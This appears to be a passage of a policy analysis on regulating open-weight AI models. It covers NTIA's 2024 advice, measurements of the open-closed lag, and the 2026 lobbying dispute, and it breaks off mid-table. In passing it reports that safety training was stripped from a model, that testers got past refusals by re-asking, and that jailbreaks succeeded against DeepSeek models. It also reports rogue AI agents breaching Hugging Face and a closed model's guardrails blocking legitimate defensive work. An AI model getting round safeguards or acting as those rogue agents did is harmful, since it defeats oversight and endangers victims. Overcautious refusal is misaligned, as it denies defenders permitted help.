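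Small increases in risk also add up. If ten releases each add 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before, the total rises by about 63 per cent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A regulator that blocks only releases adding more than 10 per cent would allow all ten if it compared each with the one before. If it measured from the original level instead, the second release would exceed the limit, because 1.05 × 1.05 is 1.1025. The agency's third condition makes this mistake easy, because the baseline rises every time someone publishes a more capable model.

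Blocking the tenth release would prevent only the last 5 per cent, as defenders of marginal risk can point out, because the other nine models would still be on people's computers. It would be misleading to say that the ban would prevent the whole 63 per cent. But officials also have to decide when to start restricting releases, and for that they need a fixed baseline. They could sensibly use both measures, and subtract any improvement in defences over the same period.

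A more serious difficulty is that nobody can recall open weights. If a closed developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. An open developer can do neither for copies that people already have, and the original safeguards are cheap to remove. NTIA cited researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Mistral had released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single company controls.

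Suppose officials are unsure whether a model is dangerous but expect to know in six months. If they wait and it turns out to be safe, the public loses six months of benefits, but they cannot undo the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous. This is a strong reason to test a model before releasing its weights, even when the danger is unlikely.

The permanence of a release is a weaker reason for an indefinite ban. The benefits also last, and they include safety research that outsiders cannot do through a chat window. Databricks told the agency that it saw the biggest risks in prohibiting open weights, because this would harm science, competition and transparency. A dangerous ability can also become less dangerous as people fix the flaws it exploits, though this works better for software than for pathogens, because a vaccine may take much longer than a software update. An American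 ban also achieves little except delay if a foreign developer releases an equally capable model.

### How the agency weighed the evidence

The clearest evidence of harm involved sexual images, not weapons or hacking. NTIA found that people were already using open image models to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. An abuser needed only a set of pictures to fine-tune such a model. Companies with closed models could block these requests more easily, but they didn't always succeed. The fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model.

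By the method of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, this is a strong case of marginal risk, because the threat was identifiable and had real victims, and openness removed an obvious defence. But most of the models were far below the size threshold in Biden's order, so restricting the large models that the agency was studying would not have stopped the abuse. The agency suggested downstream measures, such as better moderation by the platforms where people share images.

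NTIA considered three policies for the large models: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and leaving them alone or promoting them. It accepted that restrictions might keep dangerous biological models from some people and slow rival states. It weighed these benefits against the loss of research and competition, the possibility that talent would move abroad, and the legal argument that publishing weights is protected speech. It also thought a ban would prevent officials from gathering the evidence they needed to judge open models.

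The agency concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be. This was less even-handed than it sounds, because nobody could have shown in 2024 that restrictions would never be appropriate. In practice, the agency put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions. It said that strict ones "should require significant evidence of risk", while developers needed no comparable evidence that their releases were safe.

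There is a reasonable case for this, because a rule limits what people may do and the evidence on the most serious risks was thin. But NTIA admitted that evidence of danger might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model. It recommended watching the best closed models as an early warning, because open models tend to match them after months or years. It called that interval the "policymaking runway". Estimates in the comments ranged from about six months to a year and a half, though Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

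The agency used the comments selectively, but not obviously in one company's favour. Its method came mainly from academics, and its account of competition drew on Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and Intel as well as on critics of large companies. It relied on Johns Hopkins for the dangers of biological models and on OpenAI for the advantages of being able to cut off a user. The agency left open-model developers free to continue releasing weights, but responded to safety concerns by recommending that the government require audits where appropriate and prepare to intervene.

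### What would have justified a restriction

NTIA wanted officials to keep a list of specific risks. For each risk, they would choose indicators, set a threshold for action, and decide in advance what they might do. They would intervene if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

An appendix illustrates this with the risk that AI helps someone in the United States make a weapon. It uses two indicators: how much education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. Each has four levels, giving 16 combinations. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon this way with materials from a supplier that faced no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials.

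The grid lists restricting models as an option in 11 of its 16 combinations. It is the only option in two of them, where an average person or a hobbyist could make the weapon even though the materials were already heavily regulated. In three others, the suggestion is to do nothing. The agency meant the grid to show how a decision might work and did not propose these levels as policy.

The example measures what a person can do with AI rather than how much the latest release has added, so a series of small increases would eventually trigger action. The option to restrict models also covers access to closed ones. The agency therefore outlined a way to address accumulating risk, even though its definition of marginal risk leaves that problem unsolved.

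### Whether anyone built the monitoring

NTIA said in July 2024 that the government could not yet do what the agency recommended because it lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. The agency called for technical specialists, social scientists and lawyers, and for secure access to open and closed models.

Six months later, President Trump revoked Biden's order, ending its requirement that frontier developers report safety-test results. The agency had expected to benefit from those results, an important source of evidence.

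The government kept some ability to test models. The AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models before and after release, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. That September, the Center published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The Center also compared the models' abilities, the kind of comparison between open and closed models that NTIA had wanted.

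The classified benchmarking that began under the June 2026 executive order could provide the early warning the agency had in mind, at least for hacking. But developers can decline to take part, and outsiders cannot see which results would cause the government to act.

The government does not appear to have published the list of risks, indicators and trigger levels central to the 2024 plan. When officials restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, they were reportedly reacting to a warning from another company. The United States therefore followed the agency's 2024 advice not to restrict open weights but carried out only part of the monitoring that was supposed to make that advice safe.

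## How far open models trail the frontier: the dispute of 2026

NTIA's 2024 advice relied on open models trailing closed ones by long enough for officials to prepare. Respondents to NTIA's consultation mostly put this lag at six to 18 months. Measurements in 2026 put it at roughly four to seven months. That July, a Chinese open-weight model seemed to have closed much of the gap, which set off a public dispute over whether the US government should restrict such models.

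### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure the open-model lag by taking the best open-weight model available on a given day and working out when closed models were last at that level. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and found an average lag of four months.

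Their test favoured open models. They re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and they counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows why the choice of figure matters. Epoch AI scores it at 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. However, its error range runs from 148 to 159, so it may well be as good as some newer models. The four-month figure is more useful to an official who wants to know how soon an open model might have caught up, and the six-month figure to a customer choosing between models.

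Some estimates are shorter because they measure the lag only on the day an open model comes out. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used this method with a different index and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched a version of GPT-5 released 3.4 months earlier. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If a better one appeared every three months, the average lag over all days would be about a month and a half longer than the average over release days.

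A short lag can also mean a large gap in ability when the frontier is moving fast. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, and models that outsiders cannot test do not count towards the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a newer test, in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

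### The lag in hacking ability

A general index is a poor measure of any particular danger, so Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately measured how far open models lag in hacking ability. It published its first analysis in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

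The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. In the example AISI describes most fully, a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when released. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on this test was longer.

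| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Many benchmarks, averaged over every day from January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | Another general index, on GLM-5.2's release | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture | About 7 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Just under 7 months, and more than 7 |

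AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about abilities in other fields, such as biology. Its simulated networks had no defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, which a determined attacker would do.

The open models were also cheaper and rarely refused tasks. One long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

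### The forecast that the lag would grow

In 2024 there were good reasons to expect open models to fall further behind the frontier. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* for the defence think tank CNAS, suggested that growing costs and secrecy might increase the lag.

So far there is little sign of this. Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. Its estimate has since risen to four months, but that increase is smaller than the difference between the results of its generous and strict tests. AISI found that the lag in hacking ability had shrunk from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. An older comparison, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, used a single benchmark and found that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's largest Llama 3, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1, the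 first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

Costs did grow, but the followers did not have to spend as much. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute, yet it came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. Its training compute was also well below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

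Withers may yet be right about secrecy. If closed laboratories withhold more of their best models, the true lag could grow without changing the measured one.

### What officials can do with four to seven months

The lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its irrevocable release in an open one is the time available to prepare. Not all of this time is usable, because officials first have to discover that the closed model has the capability, and companies then need weeks or months to repair their systems. A government that begins a consultation at that point will probably finish too late. In 2024, NTIA took five months to get from its request for comment to its report, which contained only advice. Anyone who wants to act within the lag needs to choose the trigger and the response beforehand, as NTIA recommended.

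Officials can gain time to prepare by testing closed models before release. They can also ask developers of open models to delay release, but they have little influence over a developer in Beijing.

### Whether an open model has matched the results of April 2026

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match them between August and November. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether this would happen.

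The first serious candidate was Moonshot's Kimi K3. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that it scored 57 on a general index, only three points behind the best closed American model. But AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it together and found it far behind the leading American models at hacking.

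The test used 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, while Kimi K3 scored far lower and could not complete the hardest levels. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with an attack.

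Kimi K3 therefore nearly matched the closed frontier on a general index, but not in hacking. A later open model may have caught up in hacking, but K3's results show that officials cannot use general benchmark scores to set their timetable for a specific danger.

### The distillation charge

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on the 27th. In between, Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the Trump White House, accused the company of distilling American models. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the government could impose sanctions for such theft. Officials were also reportedly considering adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which would cut off American access to their models without a licence, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

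Moonshot denied the charge, and several AI researchers doubted it was technically plausible. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said Kimi K3's improvement came from original work on its architecture, the Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported (吕, 2026, *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*).

Distillation can explain part of a model's ability even if the developer did most of the training itself. Ten million answers of 4,000 tokens each come to 40 billion tokens, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of the text that Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. A developer could not build a large model from that alone, but it might be enough to teach an existing model to reason better, since DeepSeek had improved a Llama model with only about a million worked answers.

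Outsiders will find it hard to settle the dispute, because the closed developer holds the logs that show who queried its model and how often, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that distillation could bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the American ones, though not past them. Stopping distillation would lengthen the lag if he is right, but would do little if Moonshot is. A longer lag would benefit the public as well as the closed developers, because it would give defenders more time.

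The opposing sides were closer on distillation than they sounded. The companies that signed the Nvidia-led letter in July called it a widely used technique and asked officials not to confuse it with unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with those efforts, and Amodei agreed with that remedy. The hard part is deciding which distillation is unlawful. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that OpenAI signed the letter although it had itself accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms.

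Fear of distillation also affects what American companies release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites it as one reason the leading laboratories do not publish the weights of even their older models. The think tank proposed protecting laboratories from antitrust law so that they could cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. American developers and officials would then choose how far American open models trail the frontier. The delay would have less effect on safety if Chinese developers published comparable models sooner.

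### The letters of July

The start-ups wrote first. The Little Tech Association sent their letter to Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 22 July, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Their argument specifically concerned cheap foreign models.

The larger coalition published its letter two days later. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the first 25 signatories, including the start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator. Nvidia also had its own plans to protect. According to Yicai, the company had announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models.

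The coalition did not mention China or Chinese models in its letter, although those were the models officials were thinking of restricting. It defended open weights in general and American leadership in particular. This made the letter easier to sign, but the coalition avoided the question of whether American companies should rely on models from a rival country, which the start-ups had faced directly.

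OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were at first missing from the open-weight letter. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) described them as the closed-model leaders who would gain most from a crackdown. That explanation soon looked too simple, since OpenAI was already among 32 signatories when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported on the letter within a day of its launch. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

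Signing the letter required little of a company, because it did not commit anyone to publish a model. Three days after the launch, Nvidia gathered more than 30 companies into the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members are meant to share security research and tools. Google and OpenAI did not join, according to Shivam in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. The number of signatures is good evidence that the industry opposed a general restriction, but not that the signatories agreed about how to make open models safe.

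On 27 July, Amodei replied to the accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. He said a ban would not address his main fears. He worried most about an authoritarian government having the most powerful models, which it could train in secret and give only to its army. His second worry was misuse by criminals and terrorists, who would be unlikely to obey a rule for American businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said a ban on Chinese ones would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

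This is a good argument against the ban under discussion, but it does not apply to a rule that stops developers from publishing dangerous weights. The mandatory tests Amodei wanted come close to such a rule.

### Whether openness aids security

The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but gave several reasons for thinking that openness could nevertheless make AI safer.

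Their best argument was that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. An incident that month supports it. Rogue agents running on OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's guardrails could not identify the work as defensive. The company switched to GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

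Hugging Face had signed the letter and has an obvious interest in the story, but the problem it describes is real. The lag gives defenders a head start only if closed models will help them. Developers could fix this by giving verified security teams a version with fewer restrictions, which would be safer than relying on open models. Until they do, some defenders will have to use an open model that trails the frontier. GLM-5.2's lack of guardrails made it useful to Hugging Face, but it also makes the model useful to attackers.

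The signatories also compared open weights with open-source software, in which many people can look for flaws and fix them. The comparison only partly works, because nobody can yet read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code. The signatories were more careful on this point than Andreessen Horowitz had been with the House of Lords, and wrote that researchers "examine" a model's behaviour, which is possible. But repairing a published model does not stop an attacker from using an old copy.

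Tests of Chinese open models show both the value and the limits of examination. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests which found that the models had weak safeguards and that several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. This is useful to know, but testers can discover much of it through a paid interface too. A House of Representatives report of November 2026 warned that ordinary security checks might miss problems in such models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, replied that this was presumably true of any AI system. The delivery company DoorDash, which used Chinese open models, told the House investigators that it treated all their output as untrusted, a precaution that is also sensible with closed models.

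The letter was also right that closed models can be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The attack on Hugging Face and the sudden withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June are examples. But this only shows that closed models are dangerous too. A company can reduce its dependence on a single supplier by keeping in reserve an ordinary open model without frontier hacking skills.

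Amodei objected that open weights do not "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. This slightly overstated the signatories' position, since they had written that openness "may" be one of the most important paths to safety. But they were much less cautious elsewhere, writing for example that open models "broaden defensive capability".

Amodei gave biology as a counter-example. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. A lag of four to seven months may be long enough to repair a browser, but it is far too short to produce and distribute a vaccine. The letter's evidence and analogies came from computing, so they did not address this risk. Amodei had no proof that models could give such help either, and he asked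 for tests to find out.

Tests can settle only part of the dispute. They can show what a model can do, including after someone has removed its safeguards. But whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers also depends on how thousands of hospitals, companies and criminals use the model, which nobody can measure in a laboratory before release.

*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, published in November by the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further than the signatories did. It argues that government restrictions are currently the greater risk, and that cybersecurity worries should be about AI in general, not open models. The second argument overlooks safeguards such as monitoring and bans, which a developer cannot enforce on downloaded copies.

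### Whether limits push development abroad

The signatories warned that premature restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". They gave no evidence for this, and the warning's meaning depends on which models the government restricts.

If the United States stopped its developers from publishing capable weights, users who wanted an open model could download a foreign one. This is plausible because it has largely happened without any restriction. In August, about 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs queries to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, and its figures leave out anyone who runs a model on their own machines, but the figures do show that foreign replacements are available.

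The same fact weakens the claim that freedom from regulation keeps development in the United States. American companies were free to publish their best models but mostly chose not to, for commercial reasons and for fear of distillation. A new restriction would change little for laboratories that did not plan to publish their weights, but it would matter a great deal to laboratories such as Reflection and Arcee AI, both early signatories.

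If the United States banned the use of Chinese models, American start-ups would have to pay more for a substitute, while their competitors in Europe or India could go on using Kimi for free. Some start-ups might move abroad, but higher costs are more likely. The ban would not stop Moonshot, Kimi's developer, from developing new models.

The warning also assumes that other governments will not restrict their own developers. In July, The Wire China (2026) noted a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models, including a possible bar on public release. The draft export controls followed in October. The CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described them as a potential shift away from China's long support for open models. A ministry spokesperson said the government wanted to prevent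 attacks on critical infrastructure, much the same concern that leads some Americans to favour limits.

The draft may still permit most exports of open models. Its two-trillion-parameter test covers only models trained on "important data", a category that Chinese regulators define by the harm a leak might do. Kimi K3 meets the size threshold, but the controls would not apply to open-source technology already in the public domain, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ChinaTalk adds that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, since a model is not a physical item.

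If Beijing grants those licences freely, American limits on open weights would mostly change which country the models come from. If it refuses them for the most capable models, limits in both countries could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by much more than limits in either country alone. The coalition could not have addressed the draft, which appeared after it wrote its letter, but anyone who repeats the warning now should take the draft into account.

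### A letter that nobody has to answer

The coalition's open letter was not a response to a consultation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicised the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views. Officials have no duty to respond to an open letter, as they do to comments on a proposed rule, so they did not have to say whether they accepted the claims about security. There was also no official record to which Anthropic could add its objections. The signatories cited no studies for their claims and gave no figures.

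Officials could still act on the letter, or on private conversations with the people who signed it, without explaining why. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the voluntary federal review of frontier models that began in June. Because the review is voluntary, the exemption removes no legal duty, but if the reports are right, the government has given up an early look at the releases it would be least able to reverse.

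The lobbying later moved to Congress. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance appealed to lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, Dille reported. In 2024 the same group had wanted officials to understand the added risk of open weights first. Officials now understand part of that risk better, at least for hacking, but they have less time to prepare, according to the measurements, than most respondents expected in 2024.

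## The argument from competition with China

When the signatories of the July letter warned that restrictions would "drive innovation overseas", they were giving a narrow version of an argument that runs through much American lobbying on AI: rules at home help China. Companies made the argument most fully in the consultation on the AI Action Plan, which the White House held from 6 February to 15 March 2025. OpenAI (2025) told officials that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The argument has four steps:

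1. Regulation slows American developers.
2. Nothing comparable will slow Chinese developers.
3. The country in the lead will gain a lasting military and economic advantage.
4. The United States should therefore regulate AI lightly.

OpenAI applied the argument about competition with China to both state laws and copyright. It said state laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. It also said that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost the fair use defence, which permits some copying without a licence, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. The policies could still be right, whatever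 the companies' original reasons for wanting them.

### Whether regulation slows American developers

Complying with any rule takes some staff time, and a rule that requires tests can delay a release. The companies said little about how much time they would lose. OpenAI cited 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures, but most bills never become law, and few of these would have applied to frontier models.

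Andreessen Horowitz argued that DeepSeek's R1 model showed how "failing to prioritize competitiveness" might slow American developers and let other countries catch up (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*). But safety regulation can hardly explain why R1 did so well. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. That order had required frontier developers to submit reports, but not to get permission to train or release a model, and SB 1047 never became law.

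The companies had much better evidence about electricity. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called a potential lack of new energy supply "the core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term. OpenAI said that a transmission line could take at least ten years to complete. Anthropic (2025) wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and warned that developers might otherwise move abroad. The Commerce Department had estimated 333 hours of work a year for its reporting rule. Even ten times that would cost a company far less than waiting years for a grid connection. These delays are a good argument for faster permits, which are compatible with strict safety tests.

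The most dramatic case of regulation stopping an American model was the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which officials justified on national security grounds. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the letter covered even foreign users inside the United States. California's SB 53, by contrast, does not require developers to get permission to release a model.

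### What slows Chinese developers

China has regulated chatbots for longer than any American state has regulated frontier models. Since August 2023, companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithm with the internet regulator. They must also keep the chatbot's answers in line with "core socialist values" and, since September 2025, label AI-generated content. These rules mainly concern what a model tells Chinese users. They do not apply to models that are not offered to the public in China, and they do little about the dangers that American safety bills address, such as help with weapons.

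OpenAI itself described DeepSeek as "state-controlled", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing will slow Chinese developers. A government that controls a laboratory can also hold it back, and in October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on its most advanced models. OpenAI was right about enforcement, though. California can fine a company that does business there, but it has little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou whose weights anyone can download.

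American policy has also slowed Chinese developers by limiting the chips they can buy. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

### The size of the lead and the reasons for Chinese progress

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models is a rough measure of the American lead. By the 2026 estimates, that lead was about four to seven months, which supports OpenAI's claim that it was not wide. OpenAI's claim that the lead was narrowing is less certain, because the general lag had grown slightly while the lag in hacking ability had shrunk.

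Several things help to explain how Chinese developers stayed so close:

- They made training more efficient, as DeepSeek did with V3.
- They had good chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules and could sell to China until officials tightened those rules in October 2023.
- They rented more chips abroad. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a loophole that let Chinese developers use restricted chips through overseas data centres.
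- They could build on open American models, and American officials say they also distilled closed ones.

Lighter US safety rules would not have removed any of these advantages. Officials who want to widen the lead would do better to look at chips, security and the terms on which companies share their models.

### Whether the leader's advantage would last

In its submission, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. The first country to have such systems might use them to develop better ones, so a lead of a few months could grow instead of disappearing. Respondents who relied on this possibility had no direct evidence for it, because nobody had built such a system.

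So far, however, followers have kept catching up within months. OpenAI itself told the White House that the cost of using a given level of AI capability fell about tenfold every 12 months. That decline helps followers as well as leaders.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had a different view of how a country would win. In *Winning the AI race*, his Senate testimony of May 2025, he said that the race required "both innovation and diffusion", and that a country could win a lap but lose the race. On this view, the lasting advantage goes to the country whose technology most people adopt. The theory suits Microsoft, which sells computing worldwide, but Chinese open models were popular with OpenRouter's American customers even though the best American models were more capable, which is some evidence for it.

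If a model could give one country a lasting military advantage, it would also be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic accepted this and warned that the theft of even one frontier model could seriously damage the whole export control system, because the thief would get the results of computing power that the United States had denied it. A respondent who believes the stakes are this high has a strong reason to want the government to test such models and make sure developers secure them properly.

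### How much a rule would cost the lead

Even if the first three steps were true, the case for light regulation would depend on how much a particular rule shortened the lead. Suppose the United States is 26 weeks ahead. A test that delays every release by two weeks reduces the lead to 24 weeks. The lead does not shrink further with each release, provided developers keep working on the next model during the test.

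A rule that slows the research itself, by contrast, shrinks the lead every year. If it slows American progress by 4 per cent, the United States loses about two weeks of progress each year, and the lead lasts about twelve years. If it slows progress by 20 per cent, the lead is gone in two and a half years. A strict limit on training data might slow research in this way, which makes OpenAI's argument more plausible for copyright than for safety tests.

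These figures are based on the assumption that Chinese developers keep progressing at the same speed. To the extent that those developers learn from American models, for example by distilling them, delaying an American release also delays their progress.

### Opposite requests from the same fear

Respondents who agreed about China wanted different policies from the government, especially on chips. The consultation took place soon after the Biden administration issued its "Diffusion Rule", which divided countries into three tiers. Allies in the first tier could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries were in the second tier and faced limits, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the third.

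Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and asked the government to stop sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip that the existing rules did not cover. The H20 was worse than the H100, a leading Nvidia chip, for initial training but very good at generating text. Text generation matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well.

Anthropic also objected that a buyer in a second-tier country could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review. It feared that smugglers would use such orders to supply China. At the chip speed assumed earlier to estimate training costs, 1,700 H100s would take about 100 days to do the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5. A single smuggled order could therefore have been enough to train a very good model.

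Nvidia has lobbied for freer chip sales to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that export controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips, and that the United States is better off if they depend on American hardware. The Center for Data Innovation also told the White House that controls hurt American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress", according to Just Security. Whether these arguments are right depends on how quickly Chinese manufacturers can replace the restricted chips. Nvidia's sales would help Chinese laboratories in the meantime if that takes many years, but if it happens soon, controls mostly cost Nvidia money.

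OpenAI and Google took positions between these two. OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers but moving many more countries into the first, with no cap on computing power for that tier. Google complained of disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers but supported better funding for the export-control office. Both companies wanted to sell AI services to more of the world.

Companies that release open models concluded instead that the government should not restrict them. Meta told the White House that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", and that export controls on them would let DeepSeek set the standard for everyone else. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open models, wanted the government to prioritize using them. IBM wanted officials to control hardware but not model weights, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's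 AI stance* (2025).

An obvious problem with Meta's argument is that anyone in China can also download an open American model. Semafor mentions reports that Chinese researchers had used Meta's Llama to develop military applications. The defence think tank CNAS suggested using openness against China by having the United States quickly release modified versions of Chinese open models with the censorship removed.

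### Who answered the consultation

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract recommendations from all 10,068 responses and put them in a public database. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313 came from individuals. Over 90 per cent of these were very short and negative and made no policy proposals, and about 95 per cent concerned copyright. IFP picked out 721 submissions from organisations and found 4,784 recommendations in them.

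Export controls accounted for 194 of the recommendations, or 4 per cent, and most of those were for stronger or more effective controls. Another 156 concerned open-source AI, and 1,129 concerned infrastructure. Frontier developers tended to focus on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

IFP had an interest in the results because it had itself asked the White House for better enforcement of export controls and support for American open-source AI. Its counts also give a trillion-dollar company's request the same weight as a small charity's. But the database is public, so critics can check the classification.

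### What respondents wanted and what the plan contained

The table compares the White House's plan, published on 23 July 2025, with nine submissions. Meyer (2025) reported Microsoft's position, Platformer quoted Meta's, and Just Security summarised those of CNAS, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for AI Policy, a safety group. A dash means the issue does not appear in the organisation's main published requests or in these accounts.

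| Respondent | Open weights | Frontier testing | State laws | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support both open and closed models | Voluntary, through one federal office | Preempt laws on frontier security, such as SB 1047 | Keep the tiers, but put more countries in the first |
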